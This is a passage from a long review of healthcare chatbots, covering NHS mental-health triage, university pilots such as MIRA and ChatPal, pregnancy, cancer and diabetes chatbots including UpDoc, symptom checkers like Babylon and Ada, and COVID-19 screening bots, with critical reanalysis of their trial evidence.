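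As with Wysa's assistant, a small saving of time would cover the cost. Limbic charges £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume, with no setup fee. An average service might receive 4,800 to 7,400 referrals a year through Limbic, costing roughly £32,000 to £45,000. NICE's external reviewers estimated that, even at the highest price, the tool would break even if it saved about two minutes per assessment. Clinicians also need time to read the report, just under two minutes in one company study, which brings the break-even point closer to four minutes. That is still well below the 12.7 minutes saved in the Everyturn study.

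However, the time saved may never lower a service's costs. NICE's clinical experts expected clinicians to spend any spare minutes discussing the problem with the patient, not fitting in more appointments. This could improve the assessments, but nobody has yet measured whether it does. Limbic reports that its prediction model is about 93% accurate, but the external reviewers were unsure whether the company's definition of accuracy was relevant. NICE's experts proposed a more direct test, which would compare the problem a clinician identifies at the assessment with the result of a recognised reference interview.

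NICE's reviewers found no study that measured harm. The committee considered the risk low, mainly because a clinician still assesses the patient. The most relevant figure comes from a company survey of 17,931 users, of whom 0.8% (about 140 people) rated the process unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention. The survey could not include anyone who gave up before the end.

The studies Limbic had under way in 2025 would fill only some of these gaps. A randomised trial planned for 5,030 patients compares the Class IIa version with the older Class I version, so it can test whether the machine-learning features improve on the original chatbot, but not whether either version is better than a phone call or a web form. Early results suggested that the newer version was at least as good as the older one. A second study, planned for 300,000 patients and due to end in December 2025,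 does compare Limbic Access with other ways of self-referring. But it is observational, so it could have the same problem as the Everyturn study despite its size.

Researchers could run a randomised comparison without withholding the chatbot from any service for long. The 14 services in Habicht and colleagues' study introduced it at different times. If researchers randomised the order of launch, they could compare services that had the chatbot with those still waiting for it, and follow patients from both to the end of treatment.

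## MIRA, ChatPal, iHelpr and SISU: university and public-sector pilots

Limbic earns a fee for every referral, so the NHS services that use its chatbot also pay for its upkeep. University teams usually build chatbots on a grant, which ends after a few years whether or not people are using the chatbot. In a 2023 survey, Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar judged two grant-funded chatbots, MIRA in Canada and ChatPal in northern Europe, closest to deployment. MIRA is now open to everyone in Canada, but few people use it. ChatPal's funding ran out the year before the survey appeared.

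### MIRA

MIRA, the Mental Health Intelligent Information Resource Assistant, helps people find services and reliable information but does not diagnose or treat them. The University of Alberta develops it with the Mood Disorders Society of Canada, a patient-led charity. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* (Noble, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) reports that Canadian mental-health care is split among hospitals, community programmes and private practices, and that many people who need help don't know where to look. The project began with health workers and their families in Alberta and Nova Scotia, who were under particular strain during the pandemic.

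The 2022 version of MIRA was built on Rasa, an open-source platform. If a nurse asked it for group therapy for depression in Edmonton, it first classified her intent as finding a programme. It then picked out the details, called entities in Rasa ("group therapy", "depression" and "Edmonton"), and searched its own library for matching entries. She could also press buttons instead of typing. If she wanted to talk about her feelings first, an adapted version of ELIZA, the 1966 program, used her own words in its replies. MIRA showed crisis numbers immediately after any mention of suicidal thoughts.

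Volunteers collected resources for the library, and at least two members of a 30-person committee reviewed each one for readability, accessibility and quality. A third reviewer settled disagreements. The library held more than 750 approved resources in 2022, and the team used software to check them for later changes. The team had no real conversations to train the chatbot on, so it made up about 200 questions and used software to generate variations with synonyms and typing errors.

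Noble and colleagues hoped to recruit 1,100 users in each province. A day after talking to MIRA, volunteers would report whether its suggestions were appropriate and whether they had followed them up. The pilot would count as a success if more than half answered yes to both. This test was weak because it had no comparison group using a search engine or a printed directory. The team also expected only about 110 follow-up surveys per province, and one day is too short to get into a service with a waiting list.

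The full evaluation was due in spring 2023 and does not appear to have been published. *Facilitators of and barriers to County Behavioral Health System Transformation and Innovation*, a later study of a similar navigation tool, found no published work on what providers and other stakeholders thought of MIRA.

The team nevertheless continued the project and in 2025 rebuilt MIRA around a large language model, which still draws its recommendations from the approved library, according to the Mood Disorders Society of Canada's *Empowering Mental Health Navigation for Canadians* (2026). A separate classifier checks messages for harmful content. Version 7.0 is now live, and its entry in a directory run by eMHIC, an international digital mental-health network, reports an 83% approval rating and 65,000 resources delivered (*MIRA the Mental Health Virtual Assistant*).

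Desnoyers, Greenshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Digital Navigational Tools in the Mental Healthcare System*, report about 20 users a day in May 2026, with roughly 1,400 messages and 8,000 retrieved resources over the month. Counting each user once a day, that is about 620 visits in the month, with an average of about two messages and 13 resources per visit. The number of resources retrieved is therefore a poor guide to how many people found help.

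The directory entry gives a higher figure of 48 conversations a day for the year to July 2026. At that rate, May would have had nearly 1,500 conversations, which is more than the number of messages. Either May was unusually quiet or the higher figure includes conversations in which nobody typed anything. Both figures are very small for a national service, even though MIRA is listed in the Mental Health Commission of Canada's *MHCC assessed mental health apps*.

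### ChatPal

ChatPal was a phone app for adults in rural parts of Northern Ireland, Ireland, Scotland, Sweden and Finland, where people may have to travel a long way to see a therapist. It was available in English, Swedish, Finnish and Scottish Gaelic. Ulster University led the project with other universities, a charity and public bodies. The European Union paid about €972,000 of the project's €1.5 million budget, according to Interreg NPA's *Funded Projects 2014-2020*. The app was meant to keep people well through exercises from positive psychology, such as gratitude journals, relaxation and goal-setting.

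The researchers first asked potential users what they wanted. *Chatbots to Support Mental Wellbeing of People Living in Rural Areas* (Potts, Ennis and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops with 78 people: 40 university students and staff, 27 mental-health professionals and 11 users of mental-health services. The participants imagined a warm, positive character, aged about 30, who would check in regularly and remember past conversations. But one participant would talk to a chatbot only on an ordinary day and would "need a person" on a very bad one. Another asked how it would notice that someone was suicidal.

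The table compares their main requests with the features listed in ChatPal's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) and Information for Healthcare Professionals* and the project's papers.

| Workshop request | What the app provided |
|---|---|
| Mood tracking | A mood log with graphs |
| A place to share thoughts | A diary |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Saved diary entries and exercises |
| Rapport and natural conversation | Mostly scripted dialogue with set replies |
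| Help in a crisis | Links to local helplines |

ChatPal therefore had most of the tools people had asked for but little of the companionship. It also ran on Rasa, but the team had too little text in the four languages to train it to interpret free-text messages well. When it could not interpret a message, it replied that its intelligence was limited and offered crisis helplines.

Most people soon stopped using it. *Insights and lessons learned from trialling a mental health chatbot* (2021) classed 169 of the 211 users of an early version, or 80%, as "abandoning users". *A Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot* (Booth, Potts and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 579 adults who used a revised version. Of these, 82% abandoned it, after using it on an average of 1.3 days. The most persistent user opened it on 19 days in five months. The researchers sorted users separately in each study,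 so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that the revision kept people interested.

The main study, *A Multilingual Digital Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot (ChatPal)* (Potts, Lindström and colleagues, 2023), recruited 348 people to use the app for 12 weeks, with no control group. It measured wellbeing on a scale from 7 to 35, where higher is better. At the start, the 275 people who completed the scale averaged 20.4. At six weeks, 37 people averaged 21.2, and at 12 weeks, 19 people averaged 21.0. The differences were not statistically significant, and the paper describes them as a marginal improvement.

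Even "marginal improvement" is too generous, because most of the people in the first average are missing from the later ones. The 37 people who answered at both the start and six weeks provide a fairer comparison. Of these, 16 improved by an average of 2.34 points, 19 declined by an average of 2.43 and two stayed the same. Their average change was:

(16 × 2.34 − 19 × 2.43) / 37 ≈ −0.24

The people who stayed felt very slightly worse after six weeks, with their average score down 0.24 points. The group's average rose only because those who stayed had started about a point higher than the full group. The drop is too small to suggest that ChatPal harmed anyone, but the study contains no good evidence that it helped.

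Users were more positive in a feedback survey inside the app, where 18% of respondents called it very useful and 53% somewhat useful. Only 98 of the 348 participants answered, but Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar repeat these percentages as if they applied to all 348. The 18% who called it very useful were 18 people, or about 5% of those recruited. Just over half of the 98 thought their wellbeing had improved. Six thought it had got worse, and those who explained why mostly blamed slow replies, errors and irrelevant suggestions. The developers made the app faster during the study.

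Native speakers had trouble with the Gaelic version because they were more used to speaking the language than reading it, and some of the mental-health vocabulary was unfamiliar. Several asked for a glossary.

The ChatPal project had ended by the time Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar called it an "ongoing development project" with a definite plan for deployment. *Conversational Interfaces Supporting Mental Health and Wellbeing*, on keep.eu's record of EU-funded projects, lists the project as closed, with an end date of September 2022. ChatPal had also already been deployed, since the public could download the app from the Apple and Google stores during the study.

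### iHelpr, SISU and Shim

Several of ChatPal's researchers had worked on iHelpr, a chatbot for employees. The user chose a topic such as stress, sleep or self-esteem and filled in a questionnaire. The software, built with Microsoft's chatbot tools, calculated a score and drew coping advice from a database the team had prepared with clinical psychologists. People with worrying scores got a helpline number and an emergency contact. The papers that Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar cite, published between 2017 and 2019, deal with the program's design and usability. A trial would also need to record whether people with worrying scores called the helpline.

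SISU, from Ulm University in Germany, guided people through therapeutic writing. Each day they wrote for a set time about a painful event. The program then used prewritten prompts based on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts instead of fighting them. Bendig and colleagues (2021) tested SISU in a single group, so they could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the writing. A better trial would give the comparison group the same writing task on paper.

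Shim, an app from the Swedish company Hello Shim, taught CBT and positive psychology to people without a diagnosed illness. Ly, Ly and Andersson (2017) randomly assigned 14 of 28 people to the app. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar report that 78.6% of participants, which would be 11 of the 14 with the app, were active on at least half the days.

Potts, Lindström and colleagues describe Shim's effect on wellbeing as mild to moderate, but the trial was too small to measure such an effect with any precision. If the effect size were 0.5, the plausible range based on final scores alone would run from about −0.25 to 1.25, or from slight harm to a very large benefit. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar write that Shim performed well compared with Woebot, but the two were tested in separate trials with different participants.

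Kry, a Swedish online healthcare company, later bought Hello Shim. In 2023 Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar could not find out what had happened to the app, and they found no plans to deploy iHelpr or SISU. The status of all three in 2026 is unclear.

### What clinicians expected

As part of the ChatPal project, Sweeney and colleagues (2021) ran the survey of 100 mental-health professionals in which only 11% called chatbots very important. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar report that about 80% still expected that they would probably prescribe one within five years, although most did not know of any that were available. That unfamiliarity makes the prediction weak evidence of what the professionals will do. According to Interreg NPA, one attraction was that clients might tell a chatbot things they would not tell a professional.

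Those five years ended in 2026. Chatbots have since entered routine care in England, but mostly in a way the question did not cover. Managers buy Limbic Access for a whole NHS service, so therapists there can receive a chatbot's report without having prescribed a chatbot or being enthusiastic about them.

The answers are also a poor guide to what clinicians think of generative chatbots, because most chatbots available in 2021 used scripts. Lauri Kuosmanen, a nursing researcher who helped to build the mental-health chatbot ChatPal in Finland, remained cautious in a May 2026 presentation, *ChatPal-hanke*. Kuosmanen (2026) asked who is responsible if something goes wrong and described AI as "a tool, not a replacement". This is only one person's view.

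### Why the pilots stall

ChatPal's funding ended in September 2022, and the two papers on how people used the app and whether it helped came out in July 2023, when the project had no budget left to act on them. A company that found four in five users leaving could change the product and test it again for as long as its own money lasted. That money can also run out, as Woebot's closure after eight years shows.

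The funder had not required a permanent service either. The project's objectives were to understand what rural residents needed, pilot a chatbot and improve professionals' attitudes to such tools, so it could meet them without anyone agreeing to run the app afterwards. In its record of the project's impact, Interreg NPA mentions a chatbot, a toolkit for other developers and the survey of professionals, and classes the result as a change in attitudes.

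Health services were involved in ChatPal from the beginning. NHS Western Isles had a project budget of about €220,000, and Region Norrbotten in Sweden had €50,000. NHS Western Isles lists ChatPal as a project that ran from 2019 to 2022, and no health service appears to have commissioned it since. The project advised professionals to put up posters with a QR code or text their clients a download link. This might attract some new users, but it would not pay for servers, updates or someone to answer complaints. The trial results also gave health services little reason to fund it.

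Among other things, Kuosmanen advises future developers to choose the best possible technical platform, decide exactly who the product is for and "secure the continuity". A team has to start looking for a long-term owner early, because if it waits for its results, it may have disbanded by the time it finds one.

MIRA lasted longer partly because its owner, the Mood Disorders Society of Canada, already helped people find support, and because it did not depend on a health service buying it. The society supplies volunteers, and the University of Alberta houses the server. But MIRA's funding is still temporary, and its team is looking for money beyond March 2027. In the eMHIC directory, the team complains that grant timelines "rarely match the pace of meaningful development".

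MIRA still needs maintenance now that it uses a language model. Its team reports that unreliable service from outside providers caused delays and incomplete replies, and the team now runs 122 automated tests for relevance and safety. People must also keep the library current so that MIRA doesn't recommend clinics that have closed.

Maintaining ChatPal unchanged would have been hard to justify given its trial results. But its researchers published the chatbot's dialogue in all four languages, so another team can reuse the text without paying to write and translate it again.

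## Chatbots that support patients through pregnancy, cancer and chronic illness

Universities also built most of the early chatbots for physical health. Chatbots in this field cover topics such as folic acid, chemotherapy symptoms and insulin, so a wrong answer can do physical harm. Researchers can check the results against objective measures such as blood sugar, but most have relied on participants' self-reports.

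### Gabby: advice before pregnancy

Researchers at Boston University and Northeastern University designed Gabby, an embodied agent, for young Black women in the United States, who face higher risks in pregnancy than white women. About half of pregnancies are unplanned, so advice that starts at the first antenatal appointment can come too late.

A woman using Gabby first answers questions about more than 100 possible risks in 12 areas, including vaccinations, nutrition and medicines. Gabby then shows her the risks it has identified, and she chooses which to discuss. The script that follows depends on how ready she is to change. If she smokes and has no plans to stop, it uses motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Other scripts set goals, offer tips and assign homework. The risks she discusses go on a to-do list, which she updates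 on later visits.

In an early pilot of Gabby, a conversational agent for reducing preconception health risks, women had an average of 23 risks and discussed 11 of them with Gabby. A later trial, reported in *Reducing Preconception Risks Among African American Women with Conversational Agent Technology* (Jack, Bickmore and colleagues, 2015), randomly assigned 100 women to six months of Gabby or a letter that listed their risks and advised them to talk to a clinician. Among the 77 women with complete data, those in the Gabby group resolved an average of 8.3 risks, compared with 5.5 in the letter group.

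This count treats cutting down on coffee and giving up smoking as equal. Women in the Gabby group often improved their diet or started taking folic acid, but none of the six tobacco users quit, and only 3 of the 20 without birth control resolved that risk. Most participants came through a federal programme for peer educators in preconception health, so they probably already cared about the subject.

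A much larger trial ran from 2014 to 2018, with 528 women in 35 states. Of these, 262 had access to Gabby for a year and 266 got the letter. The women started with an average of 21 risks each. After six months, those in the Gabby group reported that they had acted on 50.0% of their risks, compared with 42.7% in the letter group, and they were still ahead at 12 months.

The difference is about one and a half risks per woman, an effect size of roughly 0.26. This effect is small but fairly reliable, since the trial was large and used an intention-to-treat analysis. *Preconception, Interconception, and reproductive health screening tools* reports that the women used Gabby a median of six times in the year, so it took little of their time. The trial did not establish whether their babies were healthier.

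Gabby has gone further than many university chatbots, with a completed study of its use in practice at Boston Medical Center (*Gabby Implementation*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva). The researchers also adapted it for young women in Lesotho under the name Nthabi, with local idioms and a new appearance. In focus groups described in *Usability and Acceptability of a Conversational Agent Health Education App (Nthabi)*, 33 women who had used Nthabi for four weeks found the changes culturally appropriate.

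### Healing at Home: texts after childbirth

The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania began using a chatbot called Healing at Home in March 2020. It texts patients for six weeks after they leave the hospital with a new baby. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff first answered the texts themselves, exchanging more than 2,000 messages with 90 patients. This showed them what patients asked, but answering the texts took too much time to continue.

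The hospital and a software company, Memora Health, used those questions to build a bank of approved answers. The software interprets a patient's question and sends the matching answer. It also sends scheduled advice, such as how much milk a baby needs, and a questionnaire that screens for postnatal depression. Some symptoms trigger a separate set of questions. Swollen legs, for instance, are common after birth but can mean a blood clot, so the software asks about other signs of a clot. A patient who is unhappy with an answer can text "TEXT ME" to reach the team.

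Over the first six months, 290 patients used the program, and 151 of them asked it a total of 422 questions. Leitner and colleagues report an accuracy of 77%, but this excludes 97 questions that the chatbot did not answer, 58 because they arrived during a survey and 39 because the team had not written any content on the subject. If 77% of the 325 answers it gave were correct, the chatbot correctly answered about 250 of the 422 questions, or 59%. The paper's percentages are not entirely reliable, however. It lists 325 as 73% of 422, but the correct figure is 77%, the same as the reported accuracy.

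Nearly everyone replied to at least one text, but only 44% ever completed the depression questionnaire, which the program sent at least three times. A hospital that relied on the chatbot to find postnatal depression would have no score for more than half its patients.

The hospital enrolled only low-risk patients, who had given birth vaginally at full term without serious complications. This excluded many of the people most likely to need urgent help, though it was a sensible way to introduce new software. Leitner and colleagues had no comparison group and had not yet reported whether the program reduced emergency visits. By 2025 more than 1,800 patients had used the program.

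A health system in Washington, DC, took a more cautious approach with its chatbots for new parents, which follow fixed rules and do not accept open-ended questions (*Increasing Use of a Postpartum and Newborn Chatbot among Birthing Individuals*).

### Cancer: answers, symptoms and decisions

Vik, a chatbot from the French company Wefight, answers questions about breast cancer. Bibault, Chaix and colleagues compared it with a committee of cancer specialists in *A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer* (2019). They took the 12 most common questions from Vik's database and randomly assigned 142 patients to read either Vik's answers or the doctors', without telling them which. The patients then rated the information from 1 to 4. The ratings counted as a success for 49 of the 71 patients who read Vik's answers (69%) and 46 of the 71 who read the doctors'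 (65%).

The researchers had decided that Vik would be non-inferior if its success rate was no more than 10 percentage points lower. They concluded that it passed easily, with a plausible range from no difference to 7 points in Vik's favour. That range is far too narrow for 142 people. It looks as if the analysts treated each patient's ratings of some 19 items as if they came from 19 different patients. Counting each patient once gives a much larger standard error:

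√(0.69 × 0.31 / 71 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 71) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 points

The 90% range, the usual one for this kind of test, then runs from about 9 points worse than the doctors to 17 points better, so Vik still narrowly passes. The result was inconclusive on 9 of the 21 individual items, including those on whether the cancer was under control and on the side effects of treatment.

The patients selected each question and saw a complete answer instead of chatting with Vik, so the trial compared two sets of written information. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Wefight, which also hosted the data. A difference of three patients is too small to support the claim that chatbots satisfy patients more than doctors do, although *The Use of Chatbots in Oncological Care* (2023), a review of 21 chatbots, cites the trial as suggesting this.

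The same review describes a chatbot that Kataoka and colleagues built to teach people with lung cancer and their carers how to manage symptoms. Satisfaction averaged 54%, knowledge did not improve, and many patients did not get a proper answer in live conversation. The Vik trial could not have detected such failures to answer, because its software never had to interpret a patient's question.

Other cancer chatbots collect information from patients. Piau and colleagues (2019) tested a partly automated messaging system for older people having chemotherapy at home. It asked patients about their symptoms and whether they were taking their medicines, so that nurses could use their phone calls for education and support. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar report that the system saved six hours of nurse time per patient. They do not say over what period, or whether the figure accounts for the time nurses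 spent responding to the system, so it is best treated as an unconfirmed estimate.

Any saving that came from making fewer calls could also deprive patients of moral support. According to the oncology review, 44% of patients in Piau and colleagues' study named such support as a benefit of ordinary phone monitoring. A later Toulouse study, *E-Care Acceptability for Older People Undergoing Chemotherapy*, was designed to give patients aged 70 and over both a chatbot and conventional calls. MedPath lists it as withdrawn, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva shows that it enrolled nobody.

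iDecide, an embodied agent for African American men, explains prostate cancer and prepares them to make an informed decision. Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar describe it as an aid to choosing treatment, but the oncology review describes the decision as one about screening. Men in a South Carolina pilot knew significantly more about prostate cancer after using it. The pilot did not test whether they then made better-informed decisions, which was the purpose of the program.

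### Karen and PACO: changing habits

Advice about diet and exercise is harder to turn into results, because people often already know what they should do. Karen, an animated health counsellor, had separate programs for exercise and diet. Its developers tested it for two months with 122 US adults aged 21 to 69 and found strong support for only one of their four hypotheses. *Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors* reports that people in the diet program ate more fruit and vegetables than the control group.

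When researchers test four hypotheses, one may succeed by luck. If Karen had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The diet result had a probability below 1%, so it would still count as significant under a common correction that divides the 5% threshold by four. This makes it reasonably convincing, though it relies on participants' own reports of what they ate.

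PACO, a Dutch program for people aged 65 and over who lived alone, had less success. It used two cartoon characters: a cook called Herman, who gave advice on food, and a peer called Ellen, who encouraged social contact. *Use and Effect of Embodied Conversational Agents for Improving Eating Behavior* (Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that recruited 51 eligible people, 19 of whom dropped out. The other 32 showed no significant change in eating or loneliness after eight weeks. Their average loneliness score went from 2.47 to 2.44.

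Low use does not explain this, since the 32 people logged in an average of 40 times, far more than most ChatPal users. Their typical weekly use did fall from 70 minutes to 22, and they spent 85% of their time filling in a food diary. In interviews, most said that they already ate well and had plenty of social contact, so they had little to improve. Some had joined mainly out of interest in research. Recruiting people who ate poorly or felt lonely would have tested PACO better, but such people may be less likely to volunteer.

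### UpDoc: a language model that does not set the dose

Research on chatbots for long-term illness was still at an early stage in 2020. Schachner, Keller and v Wangenheim (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Conversational Agents for Chronic Conditions*, found only ten studies, most of them on prototypes. The two randomised trials were the student trials of Woebot and Tess, neither of which dealt with a physical illness. A 2025 review by Altom, Taha and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Chronic Disease Management*, reached similar conclusions, but it covers the same ten studies, so it adds no newer evidence.

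UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin doses. Many people who start insulin need to raise the dose in small steps until their blood sugar reaches the target. A clinician enters a plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then speaks or types to report blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

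Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day and reports several high morning readings. Under the default limit of 20% per change, the algorithm can raise the dose to no more than 24 units, whatever the patient tells the language model. If the patient mentions a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and advises the patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 through its 510(k) process. The company had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning that it had the same purpose and that any differences raised no new safety concerns. It chose d-Nav, an existing insulin dose calculator, for the comparison. Because UpDoc also calculates doses by fixed rules from a clinician's plan, the company could present the conversation as a new way of entering data. If the language model had chosen the doses, the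 comparison would have been much harder to defend, and the FDA would probably have wanted evidence from patients.

Developers of therapy chatbots cannot easily divide the work this way, because the conversation is itself the treatment. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health.

UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for medical software with a patient-facing language model, a description that McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes to the company. The FDA's published documents describe what was cleared more narrowly. They mention only voice and chat, not a language model, and record no clinical testing. The evidence came from tests of the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely.

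The language model can still cause dosing errors, even though a separate algorithm calculates the dose. If a patient reports a reading of 116 and the software records 160, the algorithm will apply its rule to the wrong number. The limit on each dose change would reduce the harm from one such mistake, but several in a row could still push the dose too high.

The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. UpDoc can add languages, insulin brands or ways to enter data without applying again, provided that it passes set tests and keeps what the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The same inputs must always produce the same dose, so the plan would not cover letting the language model choose doses. No comparable plan seems to have governed the changes to Tessa.

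In mid-2026 UpDoc was starting pilots at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). These hospitals could measure whether patients' blood sugar improves and how often the app records a reading incorrectly, neither of which the FDA required the company to show.

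## Symptom checkers and pandemic screening chatbots

Companies had offered chatbots for physical illness for years before 2023, when Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar found none. Many were symptom checkers, which ask about a person's symptoms, list possible causes and advise how soon to get care. An American audit covered 23 of them in 2015. During the pandemic, governments and hospitals used simpler versions to screen people for COVID-19. Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT about their symptoms.

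### From symptoms to a level of urgency

Babylon Health, a London company, built one of the best-known symptom checkers. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) describe its three-layer network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. The starting probability of each disease came from population data for the user's region. Medical experts estimated how often each disease causes each symptom.

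The network's developers assume that each disease causes a symptom independently of the others, so they need only about ten probabilities for a symptom with ten possible causes. Without this assumption, they would need 1,024, one for each combination of diseases.

After each answer, the software multiplies the probability of each disease by the chance that someone with that disease would give that answer. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. As an example with invented numbers and only three possible causes, suppose a user with chest pain reports that the pain spreads to one arm.

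| Cause | Before the answer | Chance of arm pain | Product | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 70% | 10% | 7.0% | 65% |
| Acid reflux | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 12% |
| Heart attack | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 23% |

The software then picks the next question that would do most to confirm or rule out the remaining diseases.

Babylon's checker had six levels of urgency, from self-care to calling an ambulance. For each level, it multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm that would result if a user with that disease followed that advice. It added up the results, along with a penalty for using urgent services unnecessarily, and recommended the level with the lowest total.

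In the example, staying at home with a heart attack might count as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary ambulance as 10, with all other harms ignored. Before the answer about the arm, staying at home has an expected harm of 5, which is lower than the ambulance's. Afterwards it has an expected harm of 23, so calling an ambulance is the better advice, even though muscle strain is still the most likely cause. A checker can therefore give safe advice while ranking the wrong disease first. Babylon also added fixed rules that overrode the calculation for dangerous combinations of symptoms.

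### Babylon's claims and collapse

In November 2017 Babylon launched GP at Hand, a London NHS practice that offered the symptom checker and video appointments through an app. Patients had to leave their existing practice to join, and more than 100,000 eventually did. Because the NHS pays practices for each registered patient, other GPs complained that Babylon was attracting young, healthy people and leaving them with the patients who needed more care.

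Babylon had already published a test of its checker in 2016, reporting that its advice was accurate in 90% of 102 written cases and safe in all of them. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, a 2022 review, classes that paper as a commentary without peer review and records a conflict of interest. In June 2018 Babylon announced that its software had beaten the average pass mark on questions from the exam for trainee GPs. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* reports that critics disputed the method. Exam questions also include the relevant facts, which a symptom checker has to ask for.

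Baker and colleagues, most of them Babylon employees, tried to address this objection in a test that same month. Independent practitioners wrote 100 cases. GPs played the patients and revealed some details only if the checker or doctor asked.

| Result | Babylon | Average of seven doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the condition behind the case | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% |
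| Safe advice on urgency | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Appropriate advice on urgency | 90.0% | 90.5% |

"Safe" means at least as urgent as the minimum a senior doctor had set for the case, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would score 100%. In the "appropriate" row, excessive caution is also a mistake. Babylon's lead on safety is too small to show that it is safer, because 97 safe results out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 91% to 99%.

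The test also favoured the software. Every case involved a condition that Babylon's system covered, and the doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the system's list of conditions. The "patients" were GPs, some employed by Babylon, who knew how to describe symptoms. Three judges rated the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing their source. One found 52% of Babylon's lists acceptable, compared with 77% to 94% of the doctors'. That judge rated Babylon's lists higher after the team adjusted the software to make them shorter.

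In The Lancet in 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded that an earlier Babylon study had not shown the software to be better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that the software might be worse. In Canada, according to the 2020 commentary *Virtual care*, the checker sent people to emergency departments with problems that could be managed in the community. Alberta's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into the app.

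This criticism does not seem to have brought Babylon down. The company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a value of about $4 billion and expanded in the United States, where it took on the cost of patients' care in return for fixed payments. It lost heavily and ran out of money in the summer of 2023. The American company eMed bought its British business out of administration, including GP at Hand, the NHS practice that used Babylon's checker, and the practice kept operating.

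### Ada

Ada Health, a Berlin company, took less financial risk. It released a symptom-checking app in 2016 and sold the same assessment to insurers and health systems, without running its own medical practices. It appears to still be in business in December 2026, with a free app for the public and an assessment that hospitals, insurers and drug companies can put on their own websites.

Gilbert and colleagues (2020), a team led by Ada employees, tested eight apps and seven GPs on 200 written cases. Ada included the right condition among its first three suggestions in 70.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the GPs and 32.0% for Babylon. But when the apps gave advice on urgency, it was safe in 97.0% of cases for Ada and 95.1% for Babylon, compared with an average of 97.0% for the GPs.

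Babylon's score for finding the right condition was 80% in its own study and 32% in the study by its competitor Ada. Part of the gap comes from the studies' different rules. Babylon's study used only conditions its software covered and counted a correct answer anywhere in the list. Ada's study counted only the first three suggestions and treated a case as a failure if the app suggested nothing. Babylon's app suggested nothing in almost half the cases. Neither figure reliably estimates how often a member of the public would get the right answer.

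### Independent tests of accuracy

The 2015 audit, by Semigran and colleagues, had no such conflict of interest. The researchers entered 45 written cases into the checkers and compared the output with the known diagnosis and the correct level of urgency. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations. Their advice on urgency was right in 57%, ranging from 33% for the worst checker to 78% for the best.

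The checkers judged urgency correctly in 80% of emergencies but in only 33% of cases that needed no professional care. They were much more likely to send someone to a doctor unnecessarily than to miss an emergency, though missing one emergency in five is still dangerous. The cases described clear symptoms in clinical language, so the advice might be worse when frightened users describe symptoms in their own words.

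Later studies found similar variation. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 review, covers an NHS England pilot of four systems in which agreement with clinical experts ranged from 30% to 95%. It also includes a study of three checkers for abdominal pain, which matched the physician's level of urgency in only a third of cases. About 30% of their assessments were less serious than the physician's, so symptom checkers are not always cautious. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 review, concluded that accuracy was generally low for both diagnosis and urgency.

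The 2022 review describes advice on urgency as arguably more important than diagnosis. This seems right, since a doctor can correct a wrong diagnosis only if the patient goes to see one. Few studies have followed what users do after getting the advice. Xi (2026), writing for 2 Minute Medicine, summarises one by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at the care patients intended to seek and the care they got after using a checker. The patients became less uncertain and used services more appropriately. These results are more relevant to a health service than a checker's score on written cases.

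### COVID-19 bots

In March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put a chatbot called Clara on its website. It asked about age, symptoms and contact with infected people, then advised the user to call emergency services, contact a clinician or stay at home. It ran on Microsoft's Healthcare Bot service, which many hospitals also used. In April 2020 Microsoft reported that organisations had built 1,230 COVID-19 bots with the service and reached 18 million people.

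The World Health Organization's WhatsApp chatbot reached more than 10 million people. Users chose from a numbered menu to get case counts, advice on protecting themselves and corrections of common rumours, but the chatbot did not assess symptoms.

Hospitals also used chatbots to screen their own staff. Judson and colleagues (2020) describe a chatbot at the University of California, San Francisco, that asked employees about symptoms before each shift, then cleared them to enter or told them to stay away. It completed more than 270,000 screenings in about two months and shortened the queues at the doors.

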